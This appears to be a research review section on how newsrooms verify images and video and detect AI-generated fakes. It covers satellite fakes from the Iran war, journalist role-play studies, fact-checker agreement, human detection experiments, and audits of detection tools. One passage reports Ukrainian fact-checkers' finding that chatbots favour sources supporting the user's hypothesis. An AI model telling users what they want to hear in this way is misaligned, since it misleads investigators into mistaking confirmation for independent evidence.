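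A careful verifier might complete every step on the photograph of the burning bridge and find neither a contradiction nor a second witness. The verifier would then have to call it "unverified", and most desks would leave it out. That protects readers if the photograph is fake, but if it is real and the witness has stopped answering messages, the desk has discarded the only photograph of the strike.

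### Satellite images of the Iran war

Satellite images became a common subject for fakes during the 2026 Iran war. Deutsche Welle's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) gives two reasons. Many commercial satellite companies had restricted public access to their sharpest images to prevent their use in targeting, which left fewer real images for comparison. Most people also don't know what a satellite image should look like. Symeon Papadopoulos, a media verification researcher at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW that if somebody changes a small detail in a satellite image, most likely nobody will notice.

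The best-known example came from the *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper close to the Iranian state. It posted two images on X that it said showed "an American radar in Qatar" before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW found that the site was a US naval base in Bahrain. The "before" image matched a Google Earth picture from 10 February 2025, including the positions of the vehicles. In the "after" image, buildings had changed shape. AFP also reported, in the *Taipei Times*, that a row of cars stood in the same places as in the real picture, although the strike had supposedly happened more than a year after that picture was taken.

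Iran did attack this base, and *The New York Times* published authentic satellite images of the damage. Confirming the attack would therefore not have exposed the fake, just as confirming Alex Pretti's death would not have exposed the retouched portrait.

Spotting some of the clues in DW's examples takes experience with satellite images. In a picture of burning oil fields in Qatar, the fire and smoke don't look as they would from orbit. But the picture also had a Google Gemini watermark in the corner. Another image, of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery, had smoke plumes that were all at nearly the same stage, as if somebody had copied and pasted one repeatedly. AFP describes a third fake with meaningless coordinates printed on it.

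The refinery image came from an account impersonating MizarVision, a satellite analysis company in Shanghai. The company posts only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and in February it had disowned all accounts in its name on X. The impostor gave its location as "Chinatown, Portland". Anyone who looked up the company could have rejected the image without knowing anything about refineries or satellites.

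These cases are weaker evidence about trained verifiers than about the public. The *Tehran Times* post had more than 950,000 views, but the people DW and AFP interviewed had recognised the fakes, and neither outlet names a verification desk that accepted one. Lack of familiarity probably matters most for a general reporter who sees such an image on a busy night. The restrictions on real imagery affect specialists too. When pictures of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger circulated, the satellite company Vantor could show they were fake because it had its own images of the airport. Most investigators have to request or buy such images.

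### The Dungeons & Deepfakes role-play

In *Dungeons & Deepfakes*, Sohrawardi, Wu and colleagues (2024) had 24 US journalists play through invented news events to see which checks they would choose when a story is breaking. The format came from the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons. A researcher narrates the situation, the journalist says what to do next, and the researcher describes the consequences. The journalists could also use DeFake, a detection tool the team had built for newsrooms, before deciding whether to publish.

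Scott Morgan, a radio reporter, played an early version during the 2020 US election campaign and described it in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*. In it, a colleague shows him a post from Elon Musk's verified account announcing that Musk is leaving Tesla and naming a successor. Morgan has no number for Musk and can't reach the company's information office. He then calls an acquaintance at Tesla, who knows nothing about it. The successor's account has only one post. Throughout, he can publish the story as real, publish it as fake, or publish nothing.

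Morgan holds back, but the video attached to the post collects 3,000 views in 15 minutes. A new post from Musk's account then blames hackers, and in the game Tesla's shares fall by 5%. Morgan agrees to report that the account was hacked, still without confirmation. He turns out to be right, but is uncomfortable that he guessed.

The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) reports that journalists in the study usually started with familiar methods, such as calling established sources. They tended to turn to the detection tool when they ran into obstacles such as lack of time. They checked videos more thoroughly when the social or political stakes were high. It also reports that "a few" participants relied too much on the tool, especially when its result matched their first impression. CJR's account adds that participants also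 over-relied on it when other checks had been inconclusive.

A wrong result from a verification tool does the most damage when a journalist has already decided that a video is real and can't reach anyone to confirm it, because the journalist then has little other evidence. It is reasonable to feel more confident when a tool agrees with one's own judgement, but it is a mistake to give the tool more weight than its accuracy deserves or to drop the remaining checks.

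According to CJR, when the tool's result contradicted the participants' other checks, they often became less certain, and some began to doubt earlier steps or suspect other characters in the scenario. They neither ignored the contradiction, as pure confirmation bias would predict, nor simply accepted the tool's answer, as pure automation bias would. Their reaction is reasonable if the tool is good, but harmful if it leads them to doubt a genuine video that they had already confirmed by telephone.

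"A few" out of 24 is too small a number to give a useful rate. If it meant three, the true share among similar journalists could plausibly be from about 3% to 32%. In doctoral research completed in 2025, Sohrawardi extended the role-play to journalists in Bangladesh. He found that time pressure, the impact of the story and explicit suspicions all affected how participants used the tool, and he described automation bias and confirmation bias as prevalent. That is a stronger word than "a few", perhaps because the Bangladeshi journalists behaved differently or because he counted milder cases. A change in how people use a tool doesn't by itself show that they accept false material more often.

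The game probably makes journalists look more careful than they are at work. Morgan admitted that he found it easier to be suspicious because he knew that trick questions were coming. Digiday's *Reuters created a deepfake video to train its journalists against fake news* describes a small test that suggests expecting a fake affects what people notice. Reuters made a fake video of a broadcaster reading a script and showed it to about 12 producers who handle material from the public. Several who knew about the manipulation noticed that the lips didn't match the sound and that the speaker sat unusually still. Those who weren't expecting a fake noticed that something was wrong with the audio. The test included too few people to be more than an illustration, but ordinary newsroom work is much closer to the situation of the producers who weren't expecting a fake.

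### Deadlines, costs and distrust of tools

Fact-checkers often say speed is a problem. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, several people in the Middle East sent Puente images of a mass grave and told him Israeli soldiers were dumping Palestinian bodies in it. The images came from the Syrian war. He says verifiers sometimes need the courage to let others publish first, and that news outlets often dislike doing this.

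GIJN's guide sorts its advice by whether the verifier has 30 seconds, five minutes or longer. For a suspicious picture of a person, the 30-second check is to ask whether the skin, hair and grooming look too perfect for the scene. With five minutes, the verifier zooms in on pores, teeth and jewellery. Only the longest check includes comparing other photographs of the same person and looking for other views of the event. So a verifier who follows this advice on a tight deadline will judge the picture mainly by how it looks, which becomes less reliable evidence as image models improve. The guide doesn't measure how many more fakes a hurried verifier accepts.

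Limited funding also restricts the time available. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, note that the number of fact-checking projects worldwide stopped growing in recent years and fell in 2024, while many struggled with funding and political pressure. Fact-checkers broadly distrust software that could save them time. The paper cites an earlier evaluation in which journalists found that an automated tool classified only 59% of claims correctly and that only 58% of the evidence it retrieved was relevant.

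Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents about what would make automated fact-checking tools useful. They wanted a tool to show how it reached its verdict, point to specific evidence, and indicate uncertainty and missing information. Fact-checking organisations owe their own readers roughly the same things, and an overseer would need them to check an AI system's answer rather than trust it. However, in one study that the paper cites, explanations made members of the public more likely to follow an AI system when it was wrong. In another, written explanations helped members of the public recognise false information but didn't help journalists.

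In *From Trust to Truth* (Solopova, 2025), Ukrainian fact-checkers reported that chatbots often favour sources that support the user's hypothesis. An investigator who asks a chatbot for evidence that a certain army bombed a hospital may get a list of articles blaming that army and mistake it for independent support. Ukrainian fact-checkers also complained that AI tools handled the easy cases, which take a person little time anyway, but failed on the hard ones. They were using tools from 2025 or earlier, so current systems may do better.

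Interviews of this kind reveal what people dislike about their work much better than they reveal how often those people are wrong. Like published corrections, they leave out the fakes that nobody discovered. The people who agree to talk may also be unusual. Warren and colleagues received more than 200 bogus applications to take part and 31 genuine ones, and ended up with ten interviews. Surveys reach more people but also miss undiscovered fakes. In *Journalists' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Disinformation Risks* (2025), Basque journalists put the difficulty of identifying false content and deepfakes among their main worries about AI, but this doesn't show how many deepfakes they accept as real. Raemy and Puppis (2025), in *The impacts of deepfakes on journalism*, interviewed ten people at Swiss news organisations and concluded that newsrooms need technical specialists, but also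 a return to ordinary professional standards.

### Cognitive bias and agreement between fact-checkers

Researchers have listed many biases that might affect fact-checkers but have observed few of them at work. Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Fact-Checking and Their Countermeasures*, collected 221 cognitive biases from the literature, picked out 39 that might arise during fact-checking, and proposed 11 countermeasures. The review is theoretical, so it doesn't measure what share of fact-checkers' errors comes from, for example, confirmation bias.

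The same review describes how organisations try to keep one person's bias from deciding a verdict. At PolitiFact, which checks US politicians, a reporter proposes a rating and agrees it with an editor. Two more editors then review the work, and all three editors vote. One of their standard questions is whether the statement could be read another way. This process should catch many careless judgements. But the later editors start with a proposed rating and, presumably, with evidence the reporter selected. If the reporter overlooked a document because it didn't fit, all three editors could vote without knowing it exists.

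In *Relevance theory for mapping cognitive biases in fact-checking*, Masotina, Musi and Yates (2024) observed 12 news practitioners in a simulated fact-check and surveyed 40 journalists and fact-checkers. They distinguish biases that come from saving effort, for example when time is short, from those that come from existing beliefs. More time might reduce the first kind but would do less for someone who looks only for supporting evidence. However, their argument that time pressure makes bias more likely rests partly on research outside fact-checking. Observing 12 people in a simulation can also show that a bias occurs, but not how common it is.

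Another way to look for errors is to compare organisations' verdicts on the same claim. If two verdicts are opposite, at least one is wrong. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, but only 77 statements appeared in both PolitiFact's 1,178 fact-checks and the *Post*'s 325, according to Wikipedia's *Fact checking*.

The two gave the same rating on a five-point scale for 49 of the 77, according to a summary by The Washington Stand, an opinion site. Some of these matches would have occurred by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

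kappa = (observed matches − matches expected by chance) / (all items − matches expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Lim's figure was 0.47, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 24 matches: (49 − 24) / (77 − 24) = 0.47. Lim reported a kappa of 0.52 in an earlier version of the paper and described it in the abstract as much lower than social scientists accept when they classify data (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check*, 2017). The published version is milder. Lim found that the organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and that most of the disagreement was over statements in the middle of the scale.

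In a larger comparison, *Fact checking fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and the fact-checking site Snopes had examined. Before the researchers examined the matches by hand, 228 pairs, or 30%, had conflicting ratings (appendix, *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement*). That is not far from Lim's result, where 36% of the pairs differed. Their final figure of only one real conflict, which seems to contradict Lim's, came after they adjusted for minor differences between ratings.

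The most likely explanation is that fact-checkers rarely disagree about whether a claim is broadly true, but often disagree about how much a misleading detail should count against it. This is fairly reassuring for synthetic evidence, where the main question is usually whether something is real. Such disagreements would matter more for a real photograph retouched with AI.

Agreement doesn't show that a verdict is correct, either. Two organisations that rely on the same mistaken expert will reach the same wrong verdict, just as the newsrooms that ran the SalamPix pictures all agreed that they were genuine. These comparisons also don't measure the effect of deadlines, since nobody recorded how long each check took.

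### Leaving the page to check its source

The best evidence in favour of professional fact-checkers comes from *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), a study of how people judge websites. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers then at Stanford University, watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates assess unfamiliar sites while thinking aloud.

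In one task, participants compared articles from two American medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors and has tens of thousands of members. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it, largely over adoption by same-sex couples. Their names and websites both look respectable. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, while the historians were divided and most of the students preferred the College.

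The historians and students mostly stayed on the site, reading the article closely and looking at the logo, the references and the "about" page. The organisation being judged controls all of these. Fact-checkers looked at the page briefly, then opened new browser tabs and searched for what other people had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The fact-checkers also tended to scan a whole page of search results before choosing a link, while others clicked on the first one. Historians are trained to question sources, so a lack of scepticism doesn't explain the difference.

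The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in much less time, which casts some doubt on the idea that deadlines cause errors by forcing people to skip slow checks. Looking up who runs a site can take less than a minute, while reading its article carefully takes longer and reveals less. Someone in a hurry may need a better order of checks more than extra time. In the MizarVision impostor case, one search for the company would have saved an hour of studying the smoke.

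The study included only ten fact-checkers, who may have been more careful than usual with researchers watching. The websites also belonged to organisations that other people had written about. An anonymous photograph posted ten minutes ago has no such history, so a verifier who leaves the post to look for its source may find nothing, as with the burning bridge.

Even experienced fact-checkers can be fooled when they examine only the picture itself. Van Ess watched one declare an AI-made image authentic because a hand in it had five fingers. Counting fingers was a sensible way to catch fakes when image generators regularly drew six, but the fact-checker was still using it after the generators had improved.

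## Experiments on whether people can recognise synthetic media

In most experiments on synthetic media, participants get a picture, a clip or a recording and have to decide from that alone whether it is real. This puts them in the position of van Ess's fact-checker, or of a verifier when nobody can trace the item.

### The standard test and d′

In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) used a typical design. They showed 87 people 36 silent clips, one at a time and in random order. Half of the clips were real and half AI-made, but the participants didn't know the proportion. They labelled each clip "real" or "AI-generated" and could replay it as often as they liked. The researchers told them to judge by visual cues such as motion and edges. None of the participants worked professionally with AI, computer graphics or video.

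Participants were right 60% of the time. A figure like this depends on both how well people can tell fakes from real items and how readily they answer "fake". Someone who answers "real" every time would accept every fake and still score 50% if half the items were fake.

To separate the two, researchers look at fakes and real items separately and often combine the results in a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"):

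d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of real items called fake)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

Suppose Anna calls 50% of the fakes fake, and 16% of the real items. Her d′ is 0 − (−1) = 1. Ben is more suspicious and calls 84% of the fakes fake, but also 50% of the real items. His d′ is 1 − 0 = 1. Ben catches many more fakes and wrongly rejects many more real items, yet he and Anna are equally good at telling fakes from real items. Someone who calls 30% of the fakes and 30% of the real items fake has a d′ of 0 and does no better than guessing.

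Catching half of the fakes can therefore be better than tossing a coin. Anna catches half while rejecting few real items, whereas a person guessing with her leaning towards answering "real" would catch only 16%.

In Sarfraz and colleagues' experiment, participants correctly identified about 57% of the fake clips and 64% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.5. The paper reports a bias towards judging clips synthetic, but these averages imply that participants called slightly fewer than half of all clips AI-generated. The bias appears mainly in clips of natural scenery, where participants correctly identified only 48% of the real ones.

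### What the meta-analyses found

The largest summary of such experiments is by Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*. It pools 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The percentages are average catch rates for fakes, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Medium | Fakes caught | Interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% | 26 |
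| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% | 67 |

The intervals are wide despite the large number of participants because results vary between experiments, depending heavily on which fakes the researcher used. The average is therefore a poor prediction for any particular kind of fake. The differences between media are also too small, given these intervals, to say that people are better with sound than with pictures.

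Diel and colleagues conclude that detection is no better than chance because all of these intervals include 50%. But 50% is the wrong benchmark for a catch rate, as Anna's case shows. Their stronger evidence is that the pooled d′ values did not differ significantly from zero.

The abstract also gives a "detection accuracy" of 39%, which seems to contradict the 55.5%. The 39% is probably an odds ratio of 0.64 converted to a percentage (0.64 / 1.64 = 0.39), not the share of fakes detected. If the ratio compares the odds of judging a fake correctly with the odds of judging a real item correctly, 55.5% accuracy on fakes would correspond to about 66% on real items. People would then be noticeably worse at judging fakes, mostly because they lean towards answering "real".

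A later meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), found the same gap for still pictures of faces. It pooled 36 studies with 13,197 participants, whose overall accuracy was 56.1%. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues describe this as above chance, while Diel and colleagues describe nearly the same number as chance. The disagreement is largely about statistical certainty, since people were wrong more than four times in ten in both analyses.

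In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke and colleagues (2025) tried to make the test more like scrolling through a news feed. Their 1,276 participants were right 51.2% of the time. They correctly identified 64.6% of the real items but only 38.8% of the synthetic ones, giving a d′ of about 0.09. Adding sound to the same 30 videos raised accuracy from 50.7% to 55.9%, so tests with muted clips probably slightly understate how well people detect synthetic video.

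### Newer generators

Diel and colleagues finished their search in October 2024, and Cooke and colleagues warn that people may do worse on newer material than participants did in their survey. The best recent evidence on video comes from *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, including Kling 3.0 and Google's Veo 3.1, on clips of one person speaking.

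About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched muted five-second clips. Each session mixed clips from a new collection with clips from two older ones, which consist largely of swapped faces and lips matched to a new soundtrack. The volunteers judged about three-quarters of the real clips in each collection to be real. They identified 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the older collections, but only 52.6% of those in the new one. The same people judged all three collections in the same sessions, so a difference between groups of viewers can't explain the drop.

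Shykula and colleagues report that viewers caught 52.6% of the fake clips, which they call "near chance". But the viewers called only 24% of the real clips fake. If they had been guessing, they would have caught only about 24% of the fakes too, so they could still see signs of fakery in many of them.

The share of fakes that viewers caught varied greatly by generator. They caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, 75.2% from Wan 2.6 and 47.5% from Veo 3.1, but only 25.2% from LTX 2.3 when it animated the first frame of a real video. They rejected real clips at almost exactly the same rate, so they could not distinguish these LTX fakes from genuine footage. Each figure is based on only 100 to 130 answers and could easily be off by eight or nine points. Still, popularity is evidently a poor guide to how deceptive a generator is, because Grok Imagine had the highest rating of the seven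 on a public leaderboard.

In Sarfraz and colleagues' experiment, viewers recognised 79% of the image-to-video clips as synthetic. An earlier model from the developer of LTX 2.3 made those clips. The two sets of clips had different subject matter and different viewers, so the whole difference in detection rates can't be attributed to improvements in the models. But anyone who learned in 2025 that animated photographs were easy to spot would have been wrong about LTX 2.3 by the spring of 2026.

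Accuracy varies similarly for still images. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) used six image generators to recreate photographs of the sort people submit in disputes over refunds and insurance, such as dented cars and spoiled food. The 136 lay participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only 48.5% of the time on images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51.0% on images from Flux-2-Max, the two strongest generators. Neuramancer found traces of Flux 2 in the SalamPix picture of an explosion.

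People have become more likely to mistake real speech for synthetic speech. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller, 2026) compares 35,532 judgements from 1,768 listeners with results from 2021. Accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, while accuracy on fakes barely moved, from 72.9% to 71.2%. Müller concludes that people distrust real speech more but have not become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

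The d′ values suggest that listeners became more suspicious and that the fakes became harder to tell from real speech. If listeners had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes, about 80%, but they caught 71%.

The table compares these results. Its d′ values are calculated from the average rates, so they are usually somewhat lower than an average of each participant's own d′.

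| Study | Material | Fakes caught | Real items accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues | Images, audio and video | 38.8% | 64.6% | 0.09 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Video from 2025 | 57% | 64% | 0.5 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Video from seven recent generators | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.8 |
| Müller | Speech, recent | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.9 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Older video, DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 72.8% | 1.1 |
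| Müller | Speech, 2021 | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.2 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Older video, CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% | 1.4 |

The lowest value is not for the newest fakes. Cooke and colleagues suspect their participants did badly because the survey imitated a news feed, where people give each item less attention.

### When only a few items are fake

Half of the items in most of these tests are fake, which is rarely true at a picture desk. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the formula for converting test results to another base rate:

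share of flagged items that are fake = (base rate × catch rate) / (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false rejection rate)

If 50 of 1,000 videos are fake and viewers perform as they did on Shykula and colleagues' new clips, they catch 26 fakes and miss 24. They also wrongly flag 24% of the 950 real videos, or 228. Only about 10% of the 254 videos they flag are fake. Among the 746 they accept, the share of fakes falls from 5% to 3.2%, a small improvement given that they flag nearly a quarter of the real videos.

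At Cooke and colleagues' rates, viewers would flag 19 fake items and 336 real ones. About 5.5% of the flagged items would be fake, compared with 5% of all items, so an editor would learn almost nothing from a flag.

People probably behave differently when fakes are rare, which these sums don't account for. *You shall not pass* (2020), a set of experiments on spotting false identity documents, varied how often the face failed to match. When either mismatches or matches made up only 20% of cases, participants made more errors on that rarer type. The task was comparing faces, not recognising AI images, but if the result carries over, viewers would miss more than 24 of the 50 fakes and reject fewer than 228 real videos.

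Participants in detection tests also know that there are fakes to find. Most of Shykula and colleagues' volunteers called about half of the clips real, although nobody had told them the proportion. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), people who watched a deepfake of Tom Cruise without a warning were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who hadn't seen a deepfake. Other participants were told that at least one of the five videos they saw was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected the one fake and no other video. Among those who chose just one video, 39.3% chose correctly, about twice the rate of guessing. A warning seems to make people look for fakes, but it doesn't include guidance on how to recognise them.

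### More time to look

In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) randomly varied how long 50,444 people could see each image. Participants identified 77% of the AI images when they had five seconds and 82% when they had twenty.

This is good evidence that hurried viewers accept more fakes, because viewing times were assigned at random. But the effect was modest. Viewers given four times as long missed 18% of the AI images instead of 23%. The images came from 2024 versions of Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion and often contained mistakes, such as distorted hands, that a patient viewer can find. More time should help less with clips like those from LTX 2.3. Twenty seconds is also too short to phone a photographer, so the experiment provides little evidence about the slow checks that verifiers skip on a deadline.

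Other evidence on whether extra time helps is weaker. In *Warning* (2023), an experiment on synthetic speech, people who replayed a clip more often were no more accurate. Shykula and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 8.7 seconds over wrong answers and 6.5 seconds over right ones. People choose to spend longer on the items they find hard, so neither result means that extra time is useless. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), participants beat chance after seeing each face for only 2.75 seconds, but no group was given longer to look.

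Workload may matter as much as the time per item. In a pilot for *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) gave online workers eight videos each, then cut the number to four after finding that longer assignments were associated with more missed fakes. The pilot wasn't designed to measure fatigue, but eight short videos is a very light load compared with the 60,000 pictures that reach ANP each day.

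### Training and help from AI

Training can help without making people distrust everything. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, divided 1,200 Americans among a control group and five kinds of short training:

- a written list of common errors in AI images
- the same list with example pictures
- a game about finding the errors
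- practice with feedback after each answer, but no tips
- an explanation of how AI image generators work

All participants then judged 15 images. The training improved recognition of fakes by up to 13 percentage points without making participants less willing to accept real images. Some earlier training had made people reject more real images, so part of its apparent improvement came from added suspicion.

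A gain of 13 points is large for a short lesson, but it would do little for a desk where fakes are rare. If viewers in the example with 50 fakes improved by that much, they would miss 17 instead of 24, but only 13% of the videos they flagged would be fake, up from 10%. Nearly all of the wasted effort comes from flagging real videos, and this training doesn't reduce those errors.

Across the literature, the gains are smaller or less certain. Accuracy in experiments that tried to improve detection averaged 65.1% in Diel and colleagues' analysis and 62.2% in Stockner and colleagues'. The first figure includes experiments that gave people software help or exaggerated versions of the fakes, so it doesn't measure the effect of training alone. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies and found mixed results.

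Training can work partly because few people search an image systematically. Geissler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 2% of participants did so without prompting, for example by zooming in, although it improved their results. That habit may stay useful longer than any particular list of flaws, because the flaws change quickly. A list also can't help when people see nothing wrong with a fake.

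AI assistance raises viewers' accuracy faster than training does, but it may leave them no better at judging media without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each session, participants judged news headlines with pictures, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. Discussion with the chatbot raised accuracy by 21% on average. Accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start, mainly because participants missed more fakes.

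Participants' accuracy at the beginning of each session, before the chatbot responded, did not change significantly. A lasting loss of skill should have appeared there too. The decline may instead be a temporary effect of having just relied on the chatbot, or tired participants may have put in less effort at the end of a session. The study does establish fairly well that a month of correct, well-argued answers didn't teach people to find the answers themselves.

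The 21% gain probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use. Before the study, Rani and colleagues removed the six of 55 items that their system had misclassified. Participants therefore never saw an item that the system was known to get wrong, and those are the items where an overseer's own judgement matters most.

### Applying the results to verifiers

The participants in these experiments were students, online workers and other members of the public. It would be risky to assume that photo editors are much better at spotting synthetic images by eye. In Cooke and colleagues' survey, people who called themselves highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, and those unfamiliar with it scored 51.1%. This is only weak evidence about professionals, because claiming to know about deepfakes is very different from examining pictures for a living. A direct comparison would need to test professionals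 and the public on the same pictures, first by eye alone and then with an hour, a search engine and a telephone.

Verifiers should have their advantage in the second half of that comparison. Cooke and colleagues deliberately prevented participants from checking sources or reading comments, and excluded captions. The low scores in these experiments are therefore a good reason to rely on provenance, but they don't reliably show how often a careful verification desk accepts a fake.

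These experiments apply much more closely to professional fact-checking once the desk has run out of leads. If nobody can find the source of a clip or another view of the event, the verifier is in the same position as the participants. The verifier's confidence is then a poor guide to whether the judgement is correct. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants judged 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes correctly but were equally confident about both.

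Asking colleagues to look at the clip may not help either. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro collected ten judgements on each of 96 videos and found that pooling them could not identify the fakes that most people missed. Unlike pooling, discussion lets people share a source or a clue that others overlooked. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) points out that experiments usually test people in isolation, whereas users of a Reddit forum work on doubtful items together.

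A vote can even be worse than one opinion. If each viewer independently has a 25% chance of catching a fake, as with the LTX 2.3 clips, at least six out of ten viewers will catch it only about 2% of the time. If each has a 75% chance, that rises to about 92%. Having three editors glance at a convincing fake therefore adds very little to having one editor do so.

Most of the newsroom failures of 2025 and 2026 happened in conditions that made fakes harder to spot than in these experiments. The participants knew that some items were fake and had to judge every one. The editors who ran the SalamPix pictures saw a trusted supplier's name on the file and had no particular reason to ask whether the pictures were real.

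## Audits of detection tools and provenance labels

An editor who can't trace a clip or judge it by eye can turn to detection tools, which look for traces of AI in the item itself, or to provenance labels, which record who or what made it. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found that detection tools miss many of the fakes that circulate online, and that some also flag a worrying share of genuine photographs as fake. A label is usually better evidence than a detection score, but it often disappears before anyone can read it.

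### How a detection tool produces a score

A typical image detector is a neural network that developers have trained on many thousands of pictures, each with the label "real" or "AI-made". It works in four steps:

1. The software shrinks or crops the picture to a fixed size, such as 336 by 336 pixels.
2. The network converts the pixels into a long list of numbers that describe edges, textures and larger shapes.
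3. A final layer weighs these numbers by how well they separated AI images from photographs in training, and combines them into a score between 0 and 1.
4. A threshold, often 0.5, turns the score into a verdict.

A detector's score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the picture is fake only if the developers have calibrated the tool on similar pictures with a similar base rate. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which one open-source detector caught only 7.5% of 2,000 images from GPT-Image-2, an OpenAI generator that came out after the detector was trained. The detector's scores did separate the AI images from photographs, but at a much lower threshold than the usual one.

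Shrinking a picture throws away information. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two detectors that differed mainly in input image size. The detector using images 336 pixels a side rejected 8.6% of genuine photographs, while the one using 518 pixels a side rejected 1.7%.

Compression causes similar trouble because it discards fine detail, where generators leave many of their traces. *TextRich* (2026) found that a strong detector relied partly on such detail and became less reliable after JPEG compression. Compression can also make real photographs look synthetic. In tests for *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026), saving photographs in the WebP format raised their "fake" scores by 0.9 standard deviations in one version of a detector and 1.1 in another, while the scores of AI images hardly changed. If scores follow a bell curve and a threshold rejects 5% of untouched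 photographs, raising all their scores by one standard deviation increases false rejections to about 26%. A correction proposed in the same paper reduced the shift to 0.2 standard deviations or less.

Training data can hide a detector's weaknesses. If most photographs in a collection are JPEG files and most AI images are not, a network can learn to recognise the file format instead of the generator. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a test in which compression seemed to improve detection. Half of the apparent gain disappeared when every image was compressed the same way.

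A screenshot changes an image's resolution, compresses it again and may add a caption or buttons around it. To imitate such changes, *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) sent 20,000 images through messaging and social platforms two to six times each, and also photographed images on screens. Yu and colleagues ran ten detectors on the resulting collection. The detectors averaged about 71% accuracy, compared with 85% on a standard collection, though the two collections also differ in other ways.

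New generators are another problem for detectors. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who works on deepfake detection, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) that detectors go out of date if they weren't trained on the new kind of data. A newsroom may not be able to find out whether a tool was. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) left commercial tools out of its tests because their makers disclose neither the models nor the training data.

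### Five commercial tools and the Iran war

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five commercial detection tools in late April and early May 2026. Blachez and colleagues chose 15 authentic images of the Iran war from sources such as Reuters, The Associated Press and Google Earth. They then used ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to make two altered versions of each image. One version had better lighting and a blurred background. The other changed the image's meaning, for example by adding a missile hitting a ship. The table shows how many images, out of 15, each tool flagged as AI-generated.

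| Tool | Authentic images | Light edits | Misleading edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |

Hive has two figures because the audit reports nine images but also a rate of 73.33%, which would be eleven.

The tools rejected authentic images in 10 of 75 verdicts (13.3%). ScamAI had the highest error rate, at 40%. These rates are rough because there were so few images. ScamAI's true rate on similar images could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%, and even a tool that made no mistakes here might reject one authentic image in five.

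The tools accepted misleading edits in 18 or 20 of 75 verdicts, about twice as often as they rejected real images, though NewsGuard presents the rejections as possibly the more worrying weakness. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) found the same tendency in more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. The detectors and chatbots did better on real images than on fakes, and most detectors missed AI alterations to real photographs.

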